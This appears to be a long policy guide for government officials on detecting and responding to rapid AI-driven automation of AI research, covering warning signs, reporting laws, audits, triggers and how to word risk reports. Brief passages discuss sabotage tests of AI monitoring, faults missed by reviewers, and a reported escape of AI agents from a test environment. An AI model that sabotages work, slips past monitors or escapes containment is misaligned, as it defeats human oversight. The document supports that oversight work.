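| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | AI could soon take over more research | The answers leaked into the training data | Anyone with access to the model |
| Share of research work that AI does | Automation is under way | The company changed how it counts | Auditors with access to work records |
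| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Algorithms are improving faster | Better data or larger training runs | Outsiders in part, by comparing models |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Machines are replacing staff | Dearer chips or larger training runs | Financial auditors |
| Computing power used by AI agents inside the company, compared with use by customers | AI is doing more of the research | Weak sales | Auditors, and outsiders very roughly |
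| Faults in AI's work that human reviewers missed | Oversight is falling behind | Better detection afterwards | Auditors with access to records |

The share of research that AI does is the most direct warning sign, but equal increases in that share can speed up research by very different amounts. The work left to people limits the speed-up, so a rise from zero to 50% lifts the limit from one to two times the original speed, while a rise from 90% to 99% lifts it from ten to a hundred times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that research could be almost fully automated and still be held up by one human task, such as choosing its direction. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures of automation.

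Staff numbers could mislead for a similar reason. AI assistants make researchers more valuable until AI can replace them entirely, so companies might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. Layoffs would then be one of the last signs a ministry saw.

The pace of algorithmic progress is closer to what the ministry wants to know, but it is hard to separate from growth in computing power. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have improved its algorithms.

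Warning signs about oversight show whether people still control the work. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and count how often its monitoring catches the attempt. It can also recheck approved work for faults that reviewers missed. These tests do not measure the pace of progress, but whatever the pace, a company has a serious problem if it lets AI make more of its important decisions while missing more of the AI's faults.

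Most of these measures record automation that has already happened, and companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention, and suggest that outside contractors could run staff surveys to a common standard. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would not keep the figures confidential in the ministry's country, because each of the two companies could subtract its own figure to work out its rival's.

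### The latest readings

The most striking reading is Anthropic's automation index, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and its September post notes that its own models made the ratings. The definition is also weaker than the headline suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that AI "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the work they approve.

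The share of code that AI writes is now nearly useless as a warning sign because it is close to its maximum. Two headlines about Anthropic's data give different figures, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's engineers each ship about eight times as much code, but The Decoder says the real gain in productivity is unclear.

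OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the staff. An agent's day may achieve much less than a person's, and agents still did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

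METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, is measured outside the AI companies, so it is harder for them to manipulate. The Next Web reports that it has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months. But METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. This warning sign may therefore no longer distinguish good models from much better ones, now that the difference is important.

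An outside measure can also show an acceleration without showing its cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Researchers could have produced this acceleration with very little help from AI.

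Estimates of how much progress has sped up can depend heavily on when the speed-up is assumed to have started. Anthropic fitted trend lines to its own estimates of the same index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the results, reports that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the trend breaks at one model, Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it breaks at the next, Opus 4.6. The jump came with a single new model, Mythos Preview, which may be larger than its predecessors. The post suggests that, if it is, progress could return to a slower pace. An official who saw only the higher figure might think that take-off had begun.

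Converting staff productivity into the pace of progress is equally hard. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that at about a 40-fold gain, guesses that about fivefold would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. A ministry that set a trigger at twice the normal pace could judge it to be close or very far away, depending on which conversion it used.

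However, the most recent outside check, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, reports that none of the six models tested in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's tasks differ from those of a frontier company, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high index score as proof that AI can do a researcher's job.

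### What the law makes companies report

Existing laws give governments some information about AI that companies use internally, but very little of it would help detect an acceleration. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws. In the table, "EU code" means the code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

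| Rules | What the government learns about internal use | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A confidential summary every quarter of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | The data behind the summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar quarterly summary, incidents within 72 hours, and a register of large developers | The data behind the summary, and which systems those developers run |
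| EU code of practice | The company's general safety framework, and serious incidents even if it never releases the model | Detailed findings about a model that is not on the market |

New York enacted its law in December 2025, and Mondaq reports that it takes effect in January 2027. Both states require companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

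Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. One is that the scope of the rules is unclear. Both states require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that word. The scope of the EU's exemption for scientific research is also disputed. Kwon and Casper argue that it should not cover automated AI research, because a company that uses AI to build its next commercial model is developing a product. Some lawyers have read the exemption more broadly, at least for testing.

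The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. A company might assess a system in January and then retrain it daily, connect it to new tools and give it more permissions. By March the system could be far more capable. But if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to disclose any of them before the next quarterly summary. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in the model, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

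The biggest gap is that officials cannot verify the information they receive. Customers and outside researchers notice when a released product changes, but they cannot observe a system that stays inside the company. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask. California partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report risks, but New York's law has no such protection.

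None of these rules would give the ministry the readings it wants. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Even a quarterly index would have given a government only one or two readings during the jump in Anthropic's figure.

### Auditors who work inside the company

An *embedded auditor* works inside a company for months at a time, with access to its systems, records and staff, rather than just testing a finished model. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to models, data and documents but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who wrote it. A more demanding scheme sets four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors stay for at least several months and can interview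 staff about how procedures work in practice.

An embedded auditor could reclassify a sample of Anthropic's 26% without using Anthropic's models. The auditor could also learn, weeks before the next quarterly summary, that a company had begun letting agents start training runs without approval. Outsiders who see only what a company chooses to show them cannot do either, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic illustrated.

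Bodkin and colleagues also propose a *comprehension audit* to check whether people still understand the work. An auditor picks an important piece of research, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must know its design and how the code behaves, but they need not explain things about AI models that nobody in the field understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures lead to suspension of the team's authority to release products.

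There is some evidence of the problem that comprehension audits are meant to solve. One OpenAI researcher wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and Bodkin and colleagues found more code with fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody has shown that the audits work at a frontier company, and they might slow research considerably.

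Auditors who spend years in one company may come to share its views, particularly if the company chooses and pays them. The ministry's bill could have the authority appoint the auditors, rotate them between the two companies and require them to report directly to the authority. Rotation would make leaks of trade secrets more damaging, so the bill would also need penalties for disclosing them.

### What a warning is worth

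Warning signs cost money to collect, and the ministry can use its illustrative cost table to estimate how much to spend on them. If the probability of take-off is 10%, the standby power is the policy with the lowest expected cost, at 9 + 41 × 0.1 = 13.1.

With perfect foresight, the minister would wait in the two slower futures, at an average cost of 5, and cap development if take-off occurred, at a cost of 40. The expected cost would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5. Perfect foresight would therefore lower the expected cost from 13.1 to 8.5, a gain of 4.6 units, and no real warning sign can be worth more.

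Now suppose a sign raises an alarm in 70% of take-offs, but also in 20% of the cases where no take-off is coming.

| | Take-off | No take-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| No alarm | 3% | 72% | 75% |

After an alarm, the probability of take-off is 7/25, or 28%, and the standby power has the lowest expected cost, at 9 + 41 × 0.28 = 20.5. If there is no alarm, the probability is 3/75, or 4%, and waiting has the lowest expected cost, at 5 + 95 × 0.04 = 8.8. The expected cost with the sign is 0.25 × 20.5 + 0.75 × 8.8 = 11.7, so the sign is worth about 1.4 units. If it cost 1 unit to collect, it would be barely worth collecting.

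Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% would raise the value of the warning signs to about 1.9, and catching 85% of take-offs instead of 70% would raise it to about 2.1. The ministry can use these figures to estimate roughly how much to pay for auditors who make the readings more reliable.

The sign's value also depends on the starting probability. For the experts who put take-off at 1%, an alarm would raise the probability only to 3.4%. Waiting would still be the best option, so the sign would be worth nothing to them. At a starting probability of 40%, the sign would be worth about 0.9, because the minister would choose the cap after an alarm.

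All of this assumes that the standby power works equally well whether parliament passes it before or after an alarm. If waiting for the alarm raised the power's cost in take-off from 50 to 60, the sign would be worth only about 0.7, and at 70 it would be worth nothing. With a lead time of three years, the ministry would do better to ask parliament to pass the power now, and to use the signs to decide when to pause a training run.

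### Setting triggers

An *if-then commitment* states what somebody will do if a warning sign reaches a certain level. AI companies already have some for automated research. Anthropic's threshold, as quoted by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is AI that helps each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had crossed either threshold. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company has said what level of its published automation measures would lead it to limit anything.

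One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. For example, a company can stay below a limit on one benchmark while its research accelerates. The ministry can reduce this problem by requiring several warning signs to appear together, though each extra condition makes the ministry more likely to miss a real take-off.

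Even a somewhat arbitrary trigger can help people act together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to prevent a disaster. When they do not know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a common set of scenarios. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Each participant would know beforehand what the others planned to do, and the registry's staff could find gaps, such as two agencies that each expected the other to disconnect a data centre.

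The trigger also has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose the ministry wants a pause in place before AI can complete a month-long project, about 160 working hours, and needs six months to impose one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 2.8-fold in those six months, so the trigger must be set at about 57 hours. If the readings are also three months old when they arrive, it must be set at about 34 hours. Both levels are well above the 16 hours at which METR's tasks begin to run out, so the ministry would need a test with longer tasks before it could use either trigger.

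An *adaptive policy pathway* puts several triggers in sequence, so that the government starts with cheap measures and moves to expensive ones only as the evidence grows. Flood planners use such pathways to avoid building defences for the worst sea-level forecast before they need to. The ministry's pathway might look like this (all levels are illustrative).

| Stage | What starts it | What happens |
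|---|---|---|
| Watch | The bill becomes law | Companies report every quarter and auditors check a sample |
| Prepare | Two signs pass their first level, or auditors cannot verify a report | Reports become monthly, auditors work inside the company full-time and the authority rehearses a pause |
| Pause | Auditors confirm that algorithms are improving four times as fast as in 2025 and that reviewers are missing more faults | The authority pauses specified training runs for up to 60 days |
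| Return | Every sign stays below its first level for two quarters | The ministry goes back to watching |

Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. In the earlier calculation, 72% of alarms were false. The ministry's first response should therefore be one that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as monthly reports. In the table, an unverifiable report also counts as an alarm, so a company cannot avoid the trigger by withholding data.

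### Who can change the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

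The case for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones take the lead, and the pause may make nobody safer. The case against it is that a race is when companies are most likely to be close together and to neglect safety. If none has a significant lead, none has to pause, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had one. Mengesha, who described the companies' halt pledges as firm, had already criticised a proposal by Anthropic that would let developers lower their safeguards if a rival crossed a capability threshold without such safeguards. In his view, this relaxed commitments and did nothing to limit the harm if prevention failed.

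Both arguments suggest that a government should not rely on a company's pledge, even a sincere one, because the company can rewrite a voluntary trigger when keeping it becomes expensive. A law that applied the same trigger to both of the ministry's companies would remove their fear of being overtaken by each other, but not by a foreign company. The ministry, too, will sometimes have good reason to change a trigger. Its bill could require the authority to publish its reasons and wait three months before raising any trigger level, so that nobody could change a trigger in the week it was due to take effect.

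Voluntary triggers sometimes work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as its own safety framework defines them, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the company's use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training and experiments it analysed. But its use for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls take effect.

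That may be acceptable if the aim is to contain one dangerous model, but it would defeat a pause meant to slow an intelligence explosion, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on other models. The ministry's standby power covers "specified training runs", so the authority would also have to specify what the company may do with the chips while those runs are stopped.

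## Writing a report that officials can act on

The ministry's analysts now have expert estimates, scenarios, triggers and a cost table, and the minister will probably read two pages about them. The content of those pages depends partly on who writes them and who has to agree to the wording. The same is true of the outside reports that officials rely on.

### Four ways to produce a report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and its predecessor. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel's first report was the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the best-known body of this kind. Chan and colleagues had no mandate and published their paper under their own names.

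| Report | Authors | Review | Dissent | Recommends policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A chair and more than 30 writers | Outside experts, nominees of over 30 countries and organisations, companies and civil society | The text describes where experts disagree | No |
| United Nations panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Discussion within the panel, with wider consultation to follow | "Broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point | No |
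| IPCC | Hundreds of scientists, mostly nominated by governments | Experts and governments comment on drafts, then governments approve the summary line by line | Confidence ratings reflect disagreement | No |
| Chan and colleagues | 22 signatories | Comments from colleagues | The text weighs contrary evidence, but people who disagree do not sign | Yes |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lets its writers decide which comments to accept, so a government or company can object to a passage but cannot veto it. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government that supported the work. If a ministry cited the report in a negotiation, the other side could reply that it had never agreed to the findings.

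The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world, because its members serve in a personal capacity and come from every region, including the United States, China and Russia. It also worked fast, publishing about three months after its first meeting. But it covers topics ranging from farming to child safety, which leaves little space for an intelligence explosion. The panel lists self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology among possible "long-term" trajectories, but gives no dates or probabilities, so officials cannot tell whether "long-term" means years or decades. The General Assembly also barred the panel from covering military AI, although military advantage is one of the main reasons governments might race.

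Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summaries unusual authority, because governments find it hard to disown sentences that their own delegates accepted. It also lets delegates remove what they dislike. When they approved the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, they deleted charts that grouped countries by income, although the charts stayed in the full report. A full assessment takes five to seven years, which suits a problem that develops over decades.

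A signed paper is the quickest and most direct design. Chan and colleagues published in September 2026 using company figures from August and told policymakers what to do. Readers can also see who the signatories work for. However, signatories choose one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field thinks. Reports can also overlap, as the scenario teams' work did. For example, Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the Chan paper.

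The ministry's report must make recommendations, so it most resembles the signed paper. The ministry can seek outside review, as the *International AI Safety Report* did, while letting its own named authors decide the final wording and printing any serious objection they reject.

### Words for probability and confidence

Official reports often use *calibrated language*, meaning words with fixed definitions. The IPCC has one scale for likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, and another for confidence, which is how well supported a finding is. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree.

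Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. The chance of drawing a spade from a shuffled pack is 25%, and confidence in that figure is very high because nothing anyone learns next month will change it. The ministry's expert panel gave take-off an average probability of 20.5%, but confidence in that figure is low. One good audit might move it to 5% or 50%, so a minister who knows that confidence is low has a reason to pay for one.

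US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office first issued it in 2007, after the agencies had wrongly judged in a 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That estimate had stated levels of confidence without defining them. Under ICD 203, analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. They also may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could take "high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is nearly certain.

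The same word can mean different things on the two scales.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

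A 40% chance of take-off is "unlikely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. The two camps on the ministry's panel estimate the chance at 1% and 40%, and neither scale has a term that covers both.

The bands are also too wide to guide the ministry's decision. Within the range the IPCC calls "very unlikely", the cheapest policy in the ministry's cost table could be waiting, reporting or the standby power, depending on the exact probability, so a minister who read only that phrase could not tell which policy it supported.

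### How readers interpret the words

In 1951 US analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's estimates office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what this meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour, but the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

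Fixed definitions of terms such as "very likely" have limited effect because many readers ignore them. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on volunteers and found that many readings fell outside the official ranges, even when people had the definitions available. A larger study, published in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning in every sample.

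These volunteers were members of the public, and trained officials may do better. But Kent's colleagues were professionals who had written the sentence themselves.

The ministry can give a probability as a number and admit that it is rough, for example by writing "about 1% according to ten experts and about 40% according to the other ten". Some analysts object that a number suggests more precision than anyone has. However, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to a few broad categories, like those of ICD 203, made them less accurate. Those questions resolved within months, and nobody has shown that experts can make equally fine distinctions about an intelligence explosion.

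The IPCC usually attaches a likelihood only to findings in which it has high confidence. That is sensible for a body with thousands of studies to draw on. But if a ministry applied the same rule to an intelligence explosion, the minister would get no probabilities and would have to guess. The ministry should give probabilities and state beside them that confidence is low.

### What goes in, and in what order

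A minister may stop reading after a paragraph, so the decision goes first and the methods go in an annex.

1. The decision and its deadline, with the recommendation if the authors have the authority to make one.
2. The findings, each with a confidence rating and a clause on what it rests on.
3. The claims on which experts split, with the number on each side and their main reasons.
4. The results by scenario, showing where each policy works and where it fails.
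5. The options with their costs and lead times, including doing nothing.
6. The warning signs, and the triggers that would start each action.
7. What would change the conclusion.
8. Dissents, and the interests of everyone who contributed.

The split among the experts comes before the options so that nobody chooses a policy thinking the experts agree. Dissents come last because readers need to know the conclusion before they can weigh an objection to it, but they belong on the same two pages because officials are unlikely to read them in an annex.

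Each finding needs its own confidence rating. In the review by Chan and colleagues of what might stop an intelligence explosion, the evidence ranges from limited data on diminishing returns to no direct evidence on slow steps such as long training runs. A single rating for "an intelligence explosion is possible" would hide those differences and wouldn't help the minister decide which research to fund.

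### A specimen

The half page below applies this structure to the ministry's choice. Every name, date and figure in it is illustrative. Costs are on the same scale as in the ministry's cost table.

> *Decision.* By 30 June the minister must decide whether the AI bill will include a standby power to pause training runs. Parliament will probably not consider another AI bill for three years. Officials recommend including the power, provided that a pause takes effect before any appeal.
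>
> *Findings.* AI does a growing share of research at both companies (high confidence, because company records and former staff agree). Progress could continue without more chips (low confidence, because the data support opposite conclusions).
>
> *Expert split.* "Take-off" means that before 2030 AI progresses as much in six months as it did in the three years from 2021. Ten experts put the chance at about 1% and ten at about 40%. They disagree mainly about whether progress needs more chips.
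>
> *Scenarios.* Compared with reporting alone, the power costs 3 more if progress slows or continues, and saves 30 in a take-off.
>
> *Options.* If the chance of take-off is 1%, the power costs 3.5 more than waiting. If it is 40%, waiting costs 17.6 more than the power. A cap is cheapest only if the chance is above 61.5%. Reporting and the power each need about three years to set up.
>
> *Trigger.* The authority may pause specified runs for up to 60 days if auditors confirm that algorithms are improving four times as fast as in 2025 and that reviewers are missing more faults.
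>
> *What would change this advice.* Officials would change their advice if there were proof that companies could move all their training abroad before a pause took effect.
>
> *Dissents and interests.* Two experts expect a future government to use the power to favour one company. Three of the ten higher estimates come from company staff. Without those three, the average of all the estimates falls from 20.5% to 17%.

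The two sentences that compare the camps matter most, because the minister can learn from them how much would be lost by believing the wrong one. Critics can also challenge specific parts of the specimen. For example, someone who thinks the loss from the power in the slower futures would be far greater than 3 can replace that figure and check whether the advice still holds.

The single scale of loss is the weakest part of the analysis, because its weights reflect somebody's values. The annex has to state those weights, and the minister should know that different weights could change the answer.

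### Rewriting a vague sentence

Many reports on advanced AI contain a sentence like "Superintelligence could pose serious risks." This is hard to dispute, because "could" covers any probability above zero, but officials can't act on it. A writer can make it more useful by answering an official's questions one by one.

Officials first need to know what would happen, and to whom. The writer might say, "An AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could escape its developer's control and shut down the national electricity grid." Other dangers, such as a company using the system to seize power, each need their own sentence.

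The writer then adds the date, the probability and whose estimate it is, so that a sceptic can say which part is wrong: "Of the 20 experts on our panel, 12 put the chance of this before 2035 below 1%, and eight put it at about 5%" (all figures in this example are illustrative).

The official also needs to know what the estimates are based on. For example, the writer could say, "Confidence is low because no such system exists. But in July 2026, much weaker agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into another company." The writer should make clear that this incident shows that escape is possible, but not that an escaped system could shut down a grid.

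Finally, the official needs something to decide:

> Twelve of our 20 experts think there is a less than 1% chance that a superintelligent AI will shut down the electricity grid before 2035, and eight think the chance is about 5%. Confidence in these estimates is low because no such system exists. If the grid's control network failed, the operator could run the grid by hand for two days. Extending this to 14 days would cost £40 million and take 18 months, and would also protect against ordinary cyber attacks. The energy minister must decide by the March budget.

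An official can approve the rewritten recommendation, reject it or ask for a cheaper version. The rewriting also changes the argument. Because the measure helps against ordinary attacks, the minister may not need to form a view on superintelligence before deciding.

Writers will have to leave some warnings out of the report. If they cannot name a harm, a decision or anyone with the power to make it, the warning belongs in a research agenda instead.

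### Should scientific panels recommend policies?

The IPCC, the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* all avoid recommending policies. One reason is that evidence alone cannot settle which policy to choose. For example, whether to delay a medical breakthrough in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe depends on values, and scientists were not elected to make that choice. Another reason is that governments that disagree about regulation can support the same assessment as long as it makes no recommendations. A panel that backed a cap on training runs might lose the support of the countries where the training happens.

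But analysis is hard to keep separate from advice. The UN panel calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments and AI developers. This is close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel. Other people also supply the advice that scientists withhold. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026) for the launch, the Secretary-General told governments, "Do not wait." A listener could easily take that as the panel's conclusion, though he did not say what governments should do instead.

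Leaving out policy options does more damage when time is short. If a panel describes a possible intelligence explosion but not the possible responses, each government has to work out for itself which measures would take effect in time. Most do not have the staff to do this, as the UN panel itself points out.

Panels can do much of this work without choosing a policy for anyone, by making conditional statements. "A government that wants three months' warning of an acceleration cannot rely on annual reports" is a claim about evidence, and it holds whether or not the government likes regulation. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes advocates, who try to narrow the choice to one policy, from brokers, who set out the options and their consequences. An international panel can act as a broker and leave recommendations to bodies that answer to a particular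 government. The UK's Climate Change Committee, for example, recommends limits on national emissions, and a government that sets a different limit has to publish its reasons.

The same scientist can assess the evidence in one publication and recommend policy in another. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no recommendations, and seven months after its publication he signed the Chan paper, which makes many. Sceptical officials may find the report harder to trust after reading the paper, but they no longer have to guess what its chair thinks.

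### How consensus loses the extremes

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel's scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The text mentioned the omission, but many readers remembered only the range. Climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that in seeking agreement the IPCC had played down the outcomes that matter most to anyone planning for the worst.

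Extreme outcomes can drop out of a report without anyone suppressing them. They usually have the weakest evidence, so they are the easiest to cut when a group needs wording that everyone will accept. Scientists also tend to fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real danger. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama".

Under the same pressure, an AI report can lose its probabilities but keep its alarming words. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. That passage gives no probability for these outcomes, and 40 people would have struggled to agree on one. Readers can assume whatever probability suits them, as the State Department official did with "serious possibility".

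Consensus can also lead a report to leave out the least dramatic scenarios. A report that describes only steady and rapid progress would lead a government to waste money if progress stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this by including four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In one, AI progress levels off after 2025, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after about 1960. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works like a remote employee. The OECD considers all four plausible and does not rank them.

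The IPCC handled its own problem better in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea level rise that reached about one metre by 2100 with very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and said that its confidence in this was low. An engineer designing a flood barrier can use the lower figure to plan the first stage of construction and the higher one to decide how much land to reserve.

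But a rule that protected every extreme view would fill reports with made-up claims. The ministry could print a minority view if at least two experts hold it, can explain how the outcome would come about, and name evidence that would change their minds. Both camps on its panel would meet these conditions.

### How often to update

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and was supposed to be annual, but its leaders soon decided that one report a year could not keep pace with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim "Key Update" in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The update came out nine months after the original, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A second update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) followed in late November, and the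 next full edition in February 2026.

Even that edition was soon out of date. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured about three hours for Mythos Preview. The two figures may use slightly different standards of reliability, but that would not explain such a large gap. The 2026 edition also estimated that the length of such tasks doubled roughly every seven months. The UN panel wrote "four to seven months" in July, and more recent estimates are close to four.

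A ministry can calculate how out of date a report will become. If the evidence in an annual report is two months old at publication, it will be 14 months old when the next edition appears. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown about 11-fold over those 14 months. With quarterly updates that take a month to write, the ministry's evidence would be at most four months old, and the task length would have doubled over that period.

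Different parts of a report go out of date at different speeds, so the ministry could revise the readings of its warning signs every three months, and the expert estimates and cost table once a year. It should also issue an update within two weeks if a warning sign reaches a trigger, or if something listed under "what would change this advice" happens. The UN panel similarly publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on pressing subjects. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the AI institute Mila.

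Frequent updates can also wear readers out. Each should begin with whether the recommendation has changed, then list which findings changed and why. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain such changes, since a reader who finds a new number without an explanation cannot tell whether the world or the method changed. A one-page update that reports no change is still useful, because the minister then knows that somebody checked.

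### A ten-minute test

Before the report goes to the minister, its authors can give the first two pages to two officials who did not work on it. After ten minutes they take the pages back and ask each official to write down answers to these questions:

1. Who has to decide what, and by when?
2. What are the options, and how long would each take to set up?
3. What is the probability of the main scenario, as a number, according to each camp?
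4. Which claim divides the experts?
5. What does the government lose if it believes the wrong camp?
6. Which measurement would start which action, and who would take it?
7. What new fact would reverse the recommendation?
8. Who disagrees with the report, and which contributors stand to gain from its advice?

If either official cannot answer a question, or their answers differ, the writers revise that part and test it on two new readers.

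## Why warnings fail to become decisions

A minister can understand a report, agree with it and still do nothing. Acting may be riskier for the minister than for the country, another department may have the power to act, or a company may hold the evidence. Governments have faced the same obstacles when warned about wars, epidemics and pollution, and their experience gives some idea of which remedies help.

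### Blame for a false alarm

In early 2022 US intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, and roughly when, and published much of their evidence. Governments still waited until after the invasion to impose their heaviest sanctions and deliver most of the increase in lethal aid. A former US intelligence officer, writing in the national security website The Cipher Brief, blames the incentives. Politicians face visible consequences if they act on a warning that turns out to be wrong, but share the blame with colleagues and predecessors if they ignore one that turns out to be right.

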